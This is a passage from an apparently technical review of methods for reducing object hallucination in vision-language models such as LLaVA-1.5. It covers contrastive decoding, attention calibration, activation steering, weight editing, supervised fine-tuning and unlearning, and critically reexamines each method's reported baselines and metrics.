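On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CRoPS lowered CHAIR-s from 57.0% to 39.5% and CHAIR-i from 17.0% to 10.2%. Recall rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.3%, so the captions did not become more accurate by naming fewer real objects. But the baseline was nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Anand and colleagues did not test greedy decoding. The closest method they tested was beam search with five beams, which had a CHAIR-s of 50.7%, close to the 50.0% that Bendre and colleagues measured for greedy decoding on the same model. If greedy decoding would also have scored about 50% here, then about 7 points of the 17.5-point drop in CHAIR-s come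 from abandoning sampling and about 10 from CRoPS itself.

Other comparisons in the paper support a real effect. SID, which also has a cutoff, scored 48.9% under the same conditions. In a test of the image-free pass alone, removing the most attended words gave 43.2%, compared with 50.7% when the same number of words were removed at random. Uninformative noise would not produce that difference, although recall was also about 3 points lower with targeted removal.

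The evidence is thinner for newer models. CRoPS lowered CHAIR-s by 4.2 points on LLaVA-NeXT and 6.3 on Qwen2-VL. In the test by Bendre and colleagues, greedy decoding alone improved on sampling by 4.1 points on InternVL3 and 8.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. The models differ, but gains of this size can't be credited to the contrastive step without a greedy baseline. The same is true on POPE. CRoPS raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy by 2.2 points, while Yin and colleagues gained about 3.4 points on COCO by switching from sampling to greedy decoding.

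The second method, attention-space contrastive guidance, makes the contrast inside the network, in a single pass through the model. In each attention layer, the current token gathers information from the visual tokens and the text. Jo and colleagues compute this result twice, once normally and once with the visual tokens masked, and treat the difference as the image's contribution. Because masking also shifts attention among the words, they remove the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the masked, text-only result. They then multiply the remainder by a strength γ (unrelated to VCD's noise setting) and add it to the normal result.

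Jo and colleagues say they used greedy decoding for all methods, which would remove the main objection to VCD's results. With captions of up to 128 tokens, they report that CHAIR-i on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 18.3% to 4.8% and CHAIR-s from 56.2% to 21.0%. But the baseline figures look wrong for greedy decoding. They are close to what the other studies got from sampling, and they are inconsistent with Jo and colleagues' own noise experiment. There, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with a noise-free image had a CHAIR-i of 12.1% and an object F1 of 77.6, compared with 18.3% and 70.6 in the main comparison. The runs with very weak guidance also had a CHAIR-i between 12% and 14%. A fair estimate of the improvement in CHAIR-i is therefore from about 12% to 4.8%.

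Part of that comes from shorter captions. At the recommended strength of γ = 2.4, F1 was 74.4 and captions averaged 72 words or tokens (the paper uses both units), compared with 92 at γ = 1.0. If precision is one minus CHAIR-i, recall calculated from these scores fell from about 69% for the unmodified model to 61%. At γ = 3.0, average caption length fell to 26 and F1 to 51.8.

The best evidence that contrast can work comes from a milder setting, γ = 1.9, where CHAIR-i was 8.6% and F1 was 79.3. Both scores were better than the unmodified model's in the noise experiment, and they imply a recall of about 70%. The captions were about 10% shorter than at γ = 1.0 but named as many real objects. Jo and colleagues chose the strength for each model on the CHAIR benchmark, so some of the advantage may not carry over to other images.

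Jo and colleagues' POPE results repeat the pattern that Yin and colleagues found in VCD. On adversarial questions, guidance made LLaVA-1.5, which had said "yes" too often, say it less. Its false confirmations fell from about 31% to 13% and its recall from 88.87% to 79.87%, while accuracy rose by 4.1 points. Qwen-VL had said "yes" too rarely, and guidance raised both its recall, from 74.40% to 83.93%, and its false confirmations, from about 6% to 17%. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Jo and colleagues did not test whether adding one constant to every answer would have had the same effect.

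## Changing attention and hidden states during generation

Contrastive decoding adjusts the logits, the network's final output. Other training-free methods change earlier steps of the computation. Inside the language model, each token has a hidden state, a vector that every layer updates. In each layer, several attention heads combine information from earlier tokens, including the visual ones, in proportion to attention weights. These methods change the attention weights, add a vector to the internal values, or edit the model's parameters once before use.

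### OPERA: penalizing over-trusted words

*OPERA* (2023) links hallucination to "summary tokens". As a caption grows, later tokens give much of their attention to a few earlier ones, often a full stop or another word with little content, and less to the image. New words then depend on a condensed version of the text so far. In a grid of attention weights, a summary token appears as a bright column, because each token after it gives it a large weight. OPERA measures the strongest recent column and subtracts it from the score:

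- φ = the largest value, over recent tokens c, of the product of σ × w(i, c) across the tokens i that follow
- score(y) = logit(y) − α × φ

Here w(i, c) is the attention weight from token i to token c, σ scales up these small weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With σ = 50, three weights of 0.04 give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while three weights of 0.01 give only 0.125. The penalty is therefore large only when several tokens in a row attend strongly to the same token.

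OPERA needs beam search because a column of high attention takes several tokens to form. Candidate sentences that develop a strong column rank lower in the beam. If all the candidates develop one and the same summary token has dominated for a set number of steps, OPERA rolls back to that token and chooses a different next word. The method needs no example data, but users must set the penalty strength, the scaling of attention values, the number of beams and the rollback threshold.

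Reported results for OPERA conflict. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) report that OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 55.2% to 44.6% and raised recall from 73.8% to 79.2%. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) report that it raised CHAIR-s from 57.6% to 70.4% and made the output much more repetitive. But they say they used greedy decoding for all methods, which would remove the competition between sentences that OPERA relies on. Neither comparison includes ordinary beam search, which scored about 6 points better than sampling in the CRoPS experiments, so it is unclear from these tests how much OPERA's penalty adds to beam search.

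### PAI and CAAC: more attention to the image

PAI, short for "Paying More Attention to Image", is a 2024 method by Liu, Zheng and Chen that raises the image's share of attention directly. Attention weights come from raw scores through a softmax, just as probabilities come from logits. For each visual token, PAI changes the raw score s before the softmax:

new s = s + α × |s|

If one visual token has an attention score of 1 and one text token has a score of 2, the visual token gets 27% of the attention. With α = 0.5, PAI raises the visual token's score to 1.5 and its share to 38%. PAI also subtracts the logits of a text-only pass, so it is partly a contrastive method. It needs no example data, but the user has to choose α, the layers and the strength of the subtraction.

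In greedy-decoding tests by Wu and colleagues, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 57.6% to 37.4% and its CHAIR-i from 17.8% to 10.1%, while F1 stayed at 75.2. But some captions broke down. One caption for a pair of scissors mostly repeated that they were on a table with the handle visible. Repeating a real object lowers CHAIR-i by adding to its denominator, but it can't dilute CHAIR-s in the same way, so the improvement is not just an artefact of counting. On Shikra, another open LVLM, PAI reduced the AMBER hallucination rate (Hal) from 48.5% to 21.4%, but Cover fell from 51.4% to 33.5%, so much of that gain came from saying less.

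CAAC (Confidence-Aware Attention Calibration), the method of Fazli and colleagues, raises attention only when the model is unsure. If the most probable next token has a probability p below 0.25, CAAC multiplies the raw scores of the visual tokens by

λ = 1 × p + 1.5 × (1 − p)

and computes the token again. Because p is always below 0.25 when this happens, λ stays between 1.375 and 1.5, so the rule works almost like an on/off switch. It affected 14% of tokens in their captioning test. The formula also has a weakness that PAI's absolute value avoids: multiplying a negative raw score by 1.5 lowers it.

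CAAC's other step evens out attention between parts of the image. Given a plain black picture, InstructBLIP drew more than half of the image's influence from fewer than 10% of the visual tokens. CAAC records the attention weights for such a meaningless image, computes a correction that would make them equal, and partly applies it to real images:

new weights = (1 − β) × original weights + β × corrected weights

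Fazli and colleagues write that the correction preserves the total attention to the image, but their formula doesn't. For attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1, it returns 0.03 and 0.03, a total of 0.06 instead of 0.4. Unless the code rescales the result, the correction reduces attention to the image in the layers where it is applied. They used it in the first 10 of 32 layers, with β = 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.5 for InstructBLIP. Setting β to 0.9 or higher often damaged the generated text.

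With both of CAAC's steps, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s fell from 55.2% to 39.2% with recall unchanged, although captions became about a fifth shorter. On AMBER, with up to 512 new tokens, Hal fell from 48.1% to 24.8% and Cover from 50.4% to 47.6%. The baseline appears to have used sampling, since its score of 83.8% on POPE's random questions is close to what Yin, Si and Wang measured for sampling in their study of VCD and well below their greedy result. Wu and colleagues measured a Hal of only 31.1% for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER with greedy decoding and the same token limit. CAAC's improvement over that figure is about 6 points instead of 23.

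### Do hallucinated objects get less attention?

PAI and CAAC are based on the assumption that a model hallucinates because it attends too little to the image. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers had the model describe 500 COCO images, used CHAIR to sort the object words into real and hallucinated ones, and measured how much the model attended to the image when producing each word. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is highest for object words, it was nearly equal for real and hallucinated words. The same was true of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL.

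The difference was in what the attended parts of the image contained. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens, described earlier for VCD, to the visual tokens with the most attention. When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, those tokens decoded to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a cell phone, it was attending to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to "phone". A detector based on this mismatch compares each object word with the words decoded from the three most attended visual tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it found 80% of all hallucinated words, and 79% of the words it flagged were hallucinations.

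They then masked the image patches that had received the most attention and generated the caption again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something visible. The rest persisted while attention moved elsewhere, which fits the language-prior explanation. For example, the model kept mentioning a microwave in a kitchen without one. The two-thirds figure may be too high, because a regenerated caption can also omit an object for reasons unrelated to the masking.

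The remedy masks the patches in every flagged case. If the object still appears in the output, it replaces the logits for that word with those decoded from the attended patches. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that this lowers CHAIR-s from 49.8% to 26.8%, while masking alone lowers it to 34.2%. Replacing the logits can also produce nonsense. One of the published corrected captions mentions "two Hinweis signs" ("Hinweis" is German for "notice").

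Other evidence points to a difference in attention. Fazli and colleagues used relevancy maps, which trace each input token's influence through the whole network instead of reading the weights of individual layers. In InstructBLIP, the image had clearly less influence on hallucinated words than on correct ones. But its influence also declined as the caption grew, and hallucinated words came later, so position may explain part of the gap. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the amount of attention to the image to detect hallucinated objects, which can work only if that amount sometimes differs between real and hallucinated objects. According to its supplement, the measure may be weaker on Shikra, which attends strongly to the image in nearly all layers. Whether attention differs seems to depend on the model, the layers and how researchers measure the image's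 influence.

Attention weights also don't fully measure a token's influence. A head multiplies each weight by a "value" vector, which holds the information that the token passes on, so a token with little attention can still affect the output. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) took the 25% of visual tokens with the least attention in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder and replaced their value vectors with the image's average. CHAIR-s fell from 45.0% to 30.8%, while F1 barely changed (74.2 to 74.1). Doing the same to randomly chosen tokens lowered CHAIR-s only to 39.6%. When they amplified the low-attention values fivefold, CHAIR-s rose to 57.6% and F1 fell to 34.7.

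Equal attention to the image for hallucinated and correct words is strong evidence against a general lack of attention as the cause of hallucination, but amplifying attention may still help. If the visual evidence is right but a language prior outweighs it, giving the image more weight can correct the word even when attention was already normal. But more attention to a blurry patch that the model has misread could strengthen the mistake.

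### Steering with a vector

Activation steering adds a vector to the network's internal values instead of changing where it attends. To find the vector, researchers run the model on pairs of inputs that differ mainly in whether the text is faithful to the image. They record the internal values h for each and average the differences:

- v = average of (h for the faithful version − h for the hallucinated version)
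- new h = h + α × v

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the faithful versions of two pairs give (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), and the hallucinated versions give (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4). The differences are (0.6, −0.4) and (0.6, 0), and their average is v = (0.6, −0.2). If the hidden state during generation is (0.5, 0.7) and α = 2, adding αv changes it to (1.7, 0.3). If the first entry were the logit for "bench" and the second the logit for "chair", the probability of "bench" would rise from 45% to 80%.

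In this example, the added vector is the same whether the woman in the picture is on a bench or a chair. The effect of steering can depend on the image only if later layers combine the vector with visual information, or if the method chooses a different vector for each input.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DMAS, which chooses a vector according to the question. DMAS takes yes/no and multiple-choice questions from AMBER and SEED, a general benchmark. It runs each question once with the right answer appended and once with a wrong one, recording the output of every attention head at the last token. It groups the questions by meaning into four clusters and creates a "truthfulness" vector for each. When a user asks a question, DMAS uses the vector from the cluster whose average question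 is most similar.

A separate "visual perception" vector compares a clear image with a noisy one. An object detector first lists what the clear image shows. The clear image goes with a sentence naming those objects, and the noisy image with a sentence naming absent ones. The two inputs therefore differ in both picture and text, so the vector doesn't isolate visual perception. DMAS uses principal component analysis to reduce noise in both kinds of vector, then adds them to the heads where the differences are largest:

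new head output = head output + α × truthfulness vector + β × visual vector

Users must choose the strengths α and β and the number of heads K. Yin and colleagues searched 11 values for each strength and six values of K, from 32 to 1,024. F1 on POPE fell sharply when either strength or K was too high. The amount of example data mattered less, as a quarter of the examples gave nearly the same results as the full set.

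The headline result for DMAS is a gain of 94.66 points on MME's four hallucination subtasks, over a baseline of 565.33. But LLaVA-1.5 scored 604.99 with greedy decoding in the paper's own comparison of decoding methods. DMAS also used greedy decoding, so the fair gain is 55 points. Colour questions account for 25 of these, position for 20, and existence and counting for 5 each. The POPE baseline has the same problem, because its COCO scores match the sampling results that Leng and colleagues published with VCD. The table adds greedy results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which for POPE come from Yin, Si and Wang.

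| Test | Baseline used for the main claim | Greedy decoding | DMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME hallucination subtasks (out of 800) | 565.33 | 604.99 | 659.99 |
| POPE accuracy, COCO random | 83.29% | 87.1% | 90.03% |
| POPE accuracy, COCO adversarial | 78.96% | 83.6% | 83.07% |
| POPE accuracy, GQA adversarial | 75.08% | 80.9% | 81.70% |

On the adversarial questions, most or all of the apparent gain comes from dropping sampling. On the COCO set, DMAS raised recall from 72.75% to 84.67% over the sampling baseline, but its precision implies that the share of absent objects wrongly confirmed also rose, from about 15% to 19%. This looks partly like the push towards "yes" that other researchers found in VCD. Yin and colleagues did not test whether a constant push towards "yes" would do as well.

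The captioning result is stronger. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 51.0% to 30.8% and CHAIR-i from 15.2% to 11.4%. The truthfulness vector alone lowered CHAIR-s to 34.2%, a larger drop than the visual vector alone, which lowered it to 42.4%. The paper gives neither recall nor caption length for this test, so some of the drop could come from captions that mention fewer objects. The 13B model improved less, from 45.0% to 38.0%, as did four newer models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Mantis and Idefics3).

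AMBER is both a source of the vectors and a test, but this overlap seems to have little effect on its results. Vectors built from a different dataset, PHD, gave almost the same F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions (86.9 against 87.2) and an identical MME total. Vectors built only from POPE questions reached 630 on MME, so variety in the examples seems to matter more than overlap with the test.

### When more reliance on the image makes things worse

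Wu and colleagues used steering to test the visual-neglect explanation. They built one vector from conflicts between the image and general knowledge, using 51 generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a blue banana. They built a second from conflicts between the image and accompanying text, using 110 examples in which the picture shows one thing and the prompt names another.

For each example, they measured the logit of the answer that fits the image minus the logit of the competing answer. They then used linear regression to find the vector in each layer's output that best predicts this difference. Adding the vector should make the model rely more on the image, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. They applied each vector separately in layers 11 to 14 and measured CHAIR-s with greedy decoding.

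| Steering (strength 1) | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 61.0% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| Towards the image, away from the text | 36.6% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| Towards the text, away from the image | 67.8% | 65.8% | 41.0% | 38.4% |
| Towards the image, away from general knowledge | 53.0% | 64.0% | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| Towards general knowledge, away from the image | 48.2% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 40.0% |

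When text competes with the image, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra behave as the visual-neglect explanation predicts, but Qwen-VL does the opposite. When general knowledge competes with the image, moving away from the image helps LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and InstructBLIP. Moving toward the image therefore doesn't consistently reduce hallucination across models, or even across different kinds of competition within one model.

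The sweep is weaker evidence about why this happens. It does not include recall or caption length, so a vector that merely makes captions shorter would also look helpful. On InstructBLIP, steering in either direction along the text vector lowered CHAIR-s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector simply controls how much the model relies on the image. A direction learned from examples of blue bananas may also have a different effect when the model describes an ordinary kitchen.

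Context-Preference Activation Steering (CAS) uses these vectors and sets the sign and strength of each one separately for each model. It also steers more strongly at caption positions where hallucination is more common. With greedy decoding, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 57.6% to 35.8%, while F1 rose from 75.2 to 76.0. When Wu and colleagues cut all captions to 64 tokens, CHAIR-s still fell from 43.4% to 30.8%, so shorter captions can't explain the whole effect. On AMBER, Hal fell from 31.1% to 17.2%, but Cover also fell by 2.7 points.

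They tuned the captioning settings on images that were not in the test set, which makes these results more convincing than those of DMAS. But the tuning is extensive. For LLaVA-1.5, the best setting for the general-knowledge vector was −2 for captions and +2 for yes/no questions. The choice of layers also matters, because strong steering produced runaway repetition in layers 1 to 9 and had almost no effect from layer 16 onwards.

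### Editing the weights once

Weight editing removes a hallucination direction from the parameters before the model is used, so nothing has to be added during generation. It uses matrix algebra instead of gradient training. Nullu, a 2025 method, starts from pairs of faithful and hallucinated descriptions of the same images. It subtracts the hidden states of the faithful versions from those of the hallucinated ones, finds the main directions V in the differences, and projects them out of the weight matrices W:

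new W = (I − VVᵀ) × W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and a weight vector w = (1, 2), the part of w along u has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × u from w leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along u.

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, argue that a plain difference also contains ordinary meaning, so removing it damages the model. Their method, MPD, first estimates the space that faithful descriptions occupy and keeps only the part of the hallucinated states outside it:

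- hallucination part = (I − P) × hallucinated states
- new w = Q × w, for selected weight vectors only

P is meant to project onto the faithful space, but its printed formula doesn't quite match this aim, because it uses the singular vectors that describe patterns across examples rather than directions in the hidden state. Q removes the directions in the hallucination part, and MPD applies it only to the 6,000 weight vectors per layer that align most closely with those directions.

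MPD users must choose which layers to edit, how many weight vectors to edit and how large to make the faithful space. Editing layers 16 to 32 worked best, while editing only layers 30 to 32 had almost no effect. An auxiliary language model writes the paired descriptions beforehand. Zhu and colleagues tried between 500 and 5,000 pairs, and even 500 helped.

With captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 20.4% for the unedited model, 17.5% with OPERA, 15.2% with Nullu and 12.8% with MPD. The paper labels the unedited baseline "greedy" but also says decoding used beam search with three beams. If only the edited models used beam search, part of the gain comes from it.

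The benefits were much smaller on other benchmarks. On AMBER, MPD lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal only from 26.4% to 25.1% and raised Cover from 50.5% to 51.2%, while Nullu left Hal almost unchanged at 26.3%. Zhu and colleagues report that MPD preserves 97.4% of general generative ability, based on MME and LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images. On MMHal-Bench, however, MPD lowered LLaVA-1.5's average grade from 2.26 to 1.57 out of 6, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 60% to 58%. Nullu gave a similar average grade, 1.61, but raised the share of answers with a hallucination to 71%.

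## Supervised fine-tuning on faithful data

Most training-free methods have to intervene every time an LVLM generates text, whereas a fine-tuned model needs no extra steps. The simplest form of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers. For an image v, a question x and an example answer y of n tokens, it minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EFUF*, define as the average over the answer's tokens:

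loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(y_i | v, x, y_<i)

At each position, the model receives the image, the question and the correct preceding tokens. The less probability it gives the next correct token, the higher the loss. In the earlier example, the model gave "bench" 38% and "chair" 62% after "a woman sitting on a". If the training answer has "bench", the loss for that token is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. Raising "bench" to 60% lowers the loss to 0.51, and "chair" falls to 40% because the probabilities must sum to 100%.

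Supervised fine-tuning corrects a mistake only where the example answer and the model's own text begin the same way. Suppose the model would write "Next to her is a handbag" when there is no handbag. If no example answer contains "Next to her is a", the loss doesn't penalize the invented handbag. Training raises the probability of correct text, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of the model's own errors and can even raise it. *ORPO* (2024) reports that when a small text-only model was trained on only the better answer from each pair, the probability of the worse answer also rose.

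Supervised training can change the kind of answer a model gives. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists four kinds of data for this purpose: negative examples, counterfactual examples, examples of reasoning, and existing data with the errors removed. Developers can also train a model to flag its own doubtful phrases, as in REVERSE.

### Questions whose answer is "no"

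LRV-Instruction, an early dataset of negative examples, was made to address the bias towards "yes". In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write more than 400,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4 worked from text alone, but the text was more detailed than that used for LLaVA's data, with captions and positions for about 21 regions per image. The researchers limited answers to 30 words to reduce invented details.

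The negative instructions mention an object that is not in the image, give a real object the wrong attribute, or change a fact such as a name or date. The correct answer points out the error. In a sample of 500 instructions, expert annotators found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the data still contained a fair number of errors.

Liu and colleagues replaced the LLaVA data in the training mix of mPLUG-Owl, an open 7B model, with LRV-Instruction. The model's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 52% to 86%, but on the adversarial ones only from 60% to 65%. On MME, accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions whose answer is "no" and from 62% to 69% on those whose answer is "yes", so the improvement was not just a shift toward one answer. Some of it probably came from the greater variety of tasks in the new data.

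A separate experiment varied only the ratio of positive to negative instructions in the training data. With two positive instructions for every negative one, the model answered 95% of positive test questions correctly but fewer than 60% of negative ones. With equal numbers, it answered 92% of positive questions and at least 80% of negative ones correctly. Training on negative instructions alone cut accuracy on positive questions to 10%.

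### Learning when to stop

Sun and colleagues found that, in learning by imitation, even correct examples can cause hallucination if they include more detail than the model can detect. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, traced part of this problem to the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which a model produces to finish its answer. If a training caption continues past the point where the model would have stopped, the ordinary loss lowers the probability of EOS there, so the model learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can detect.

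Experiments with LLaVA-1.5 suggest that the model compares its text with the image before stopping. Adding noise to the image, which left less to describe, made the end-of-sequence (EOS) token more probable. Attaching a second image or hiding the start of the caption made it less probable.

The remedy leaves EOS out of the softmax wherever the training caption continues. Suppose that after the third sentence the only candidates are EOS, with a logit of 2, and "The", the next word of the training caption, with a logit of 1. The ordinary softmax gives "The" a probability of 27%, and training lowers the logit of EOS to raise that probability. Without EOS in the softmax, "The" has a probability of 100%, so the loss is zero and the logit of EOS doesn't change. Where the caption ends, the loss is the usual one.

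One pass through LLaVA's own instruction data with this loss cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s from 50.0% to 36.8% and its CHAIR-i from 15.4% to 11.3%. Captions became about a quarter shorter, but recall fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%, so the missing text contained a high share of invented objects. Cutting captions short or adding a length penalty gave a worse trade-off. Ordinary supervised training on the same data left hallucination unchanged, which is good evidence that the changed loss caused the improvement. The method doesn't make the model better at recognising objects, and Yue and colleagues tested it only on descriptions.

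Another option is to edit the captions to fit the model. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) turned each detail of a caption into a question, asked the model each question several times, and had Gemini remove or generalize the details the model often got wrong. "Three limousines", for instance, became "vehicles". When they trained LLaVA-7B on edited human-written captions, the share of its claims that human raters judged false fell from 33.4% to 17.1%. But the share of reference details it covered also fell, from 48.1% to 31.8%, and its captions were half as long. This loss of detail is much larger than the one Yue and colleagues reported, although the measures differ and the human ratings cover only 20 images per model.

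### POPEv2: masked objects in training images

A model can hallucinate even on images it was trained on with accurate captions, so better captions alone can't solve the problem. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe images from its own training data. By the CHAIR measure, the original captions contained almost no hallucinated objects, but the new ones contained many.

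Their benchmark, POPEv2, uses 500 images from COCO's training set, which many developers use. In each image, the researchers covered one object with a black rectangle, choosing objects that took up 5% to 25% of the picture. Human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. The model answers the same question, such as "Is there a laptop in the image?", about the original and the masked version, for a total of 1,000 questions. The main new score is the true negative rate, the share of masked objects that the model correctly says are absent.

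LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 95.4% of the visible objects but had a true negative rate of only 49.0%. Three sizes of InternVL2 scored 64% to 65%. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2-VL scored 94.2% with 2 billion parameters, 77.8% with 7 billion and 64.2% with 72 billion.

These scores alone don't show that training on an image makes hallucination worse, because a black rectangle on someone's lap suggests a laptop whether or not the model has seen the image before. They need to be compared with scores on a second set, which Li and colleagues built in the same way from COCO's validation images. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 on these unseen images, which supports their claim that models hallucinate more on training images, but only for LLaVA-1.5.

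### Is the output head to blame?

Li and colleagues then looked for the part of the network where the error arises. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal values as input, to tell whether an image contains a dog. They used 7,000 ordinary images, half of them with dogs, and set aside one in eight of the 7,000 for validation. They then tested the probes on 177 images in which a black rectangle covered the dog.

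Probes on the visual features were 100% accurate at the start of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model and still 94.92% accurate at its last layer, but the model's own answers were right only 80.79% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the LM head, the final matrix that turns hidden states into logits.

The test is weaker than these figures suggest. The correct answer was "no" for all 177 images, so a probe that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Dogs also seem to be an easy case, since the same model recognised the absence of only 49% of masked objects in POPEv2. Finally, the probes averaged the values of many tokens, whereas the output head receives only the last one, so information about the dog could be in the visual tokens without reaching the token that produces the answer.

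Other studies support the broader claim that models encode more than they use. Bendre and colleagues, in their study of contrastive decoding, could detect an object's presence from LLaVA-1.5's early layers. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occur even though the model has encoded the necessary evidence, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. But such errors can arise anywhere between the encoded evidence and the answer. *STATUS Bench* (2025) points more directly to the head. In tests on small differences between two images, Qwen2.5-VL preserved the difference up to the final layer in 73.76% of cases.

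*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) cautions that a probe can also pick up information that the model's own computation doesn't use. The image encoder matters too, because retraining the output head can't supply details that the encoder missed. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models with CLIP made fewer errors about which objects were present, while those with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, did better on colours and actions.

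### Obliviate: unlearning the model's own errors

Li and colleagues propose Obliviate, which adds a direct penalty for hallucinated text to the supervised loss. The model first writes new captions for its training images. Software compares the objects in each new caption with those in the training caption and extracts the phrases that contain hallucinated ones, such as "and a dining table". It includes the words around the object because a phrase like "the room also contains a" prompts the model to name another object. It also splits the caption at every correctly named object so that training doesn't penalize true content.

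Training then minimizes two terms:

- supervised term = −Σ log p(example answer)
- unlearning term = Σ log p(hallucinated phrase, given the model's own preceding text)
- total loss = supervised term + α × unlearning term

The unlearning term has no minus sign, so minimizing the loss makes the phrase less probable. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, the penalty could keep changing the model indefinitely, so α has to be small. In a test with 2,000 hallucinated captions, α = 0.02 lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a hallucination from 46.7% to 38.0%. At α = 0.05, the share rose to 49.8%, and the model sometimes repeated itself.

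Obliviate changes only the output head, about 2% of the parameters. The table shows results before and after Obliviate. The first two columns of scores come from POPEv2 and the last from Object HalBench, a captioning test based on CHAIR. The "after" figures for visible objects are calculated from the F1 and other scores that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Masked objects correctly denied | Visible objects confirmed | Captions with a hallucination |
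|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0% → 77.4% | 94.4% → 83.8% | 44.7% → 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% → 70.4% | 94.4% → 91.6% | 19.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
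| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

Overall accuracy on POPEv2 rose for every model, from 72.2% to 83.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 79.4% to 87.7% for the largest Qwen2-VL. But six of the seven models also missed more of the visible objects. Qwen2-VL-2B, the only one that had answered "yes" too rarely, missed fewer. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. Li and colleagues did not test whether adding a constant to every answer, the control that Bendre and colleagues used on VCD, would raise accuracy as much.

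Obliviate reduced hallucination in captions a lot for LLaVA-1.5 but very little for the newer models. The amount of training data explains some of this difference, since LLaVA-1.5 was trained on 12,000 hallucinated captions and the newer models on 2,000. But with only 2,000, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate still fell by almost 9 points, compared with 0.2 to 1.7 points for the newer models. The method works on models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the evidence for the largest comes almost entirely from yes/no questions. The captioning results also leave out recall and caption length, so they don't show how many real objects the captions stopped mentioning.

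More unlearning data also made LLaVA-1.5-7B miss more visible objects. With 2,000 hallucinated captions, the model confirmed about 91% of the visible objects in POPEv2, compared with 82% after the full training. It denied 82.2% of the masked objects, nearly as many as after the full training.

The gain on the original POPE is smaller than it appears. Li and colleagues report that F1 on adversarial questions rose from 77.57 to 84.50, but the baseline matches the one that Leng and colleagues obtained by sampling. Greedy decoding reaches an F1 of about 82, judging by the accuracy and share of "yes" answers in tests by Yin, Si and Wang.

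General ability held up well, with scores on LLaVA-Bench rising for all seven models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's total on MME's perception tasks rose from 1,273 to 1,365, and its score for reading text in images rose from 92.5 to 152.5 out of 200. Since the encoder and the language model's layers hadn't changed, the model must have made better use of the information it already extracted from images, or become less biased towards "yes". Restricting training to the head seems to matter. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, its F1 on POPEv2 fell from 81.91 to 80.44, whereas Obliviate raised it to 83.38.

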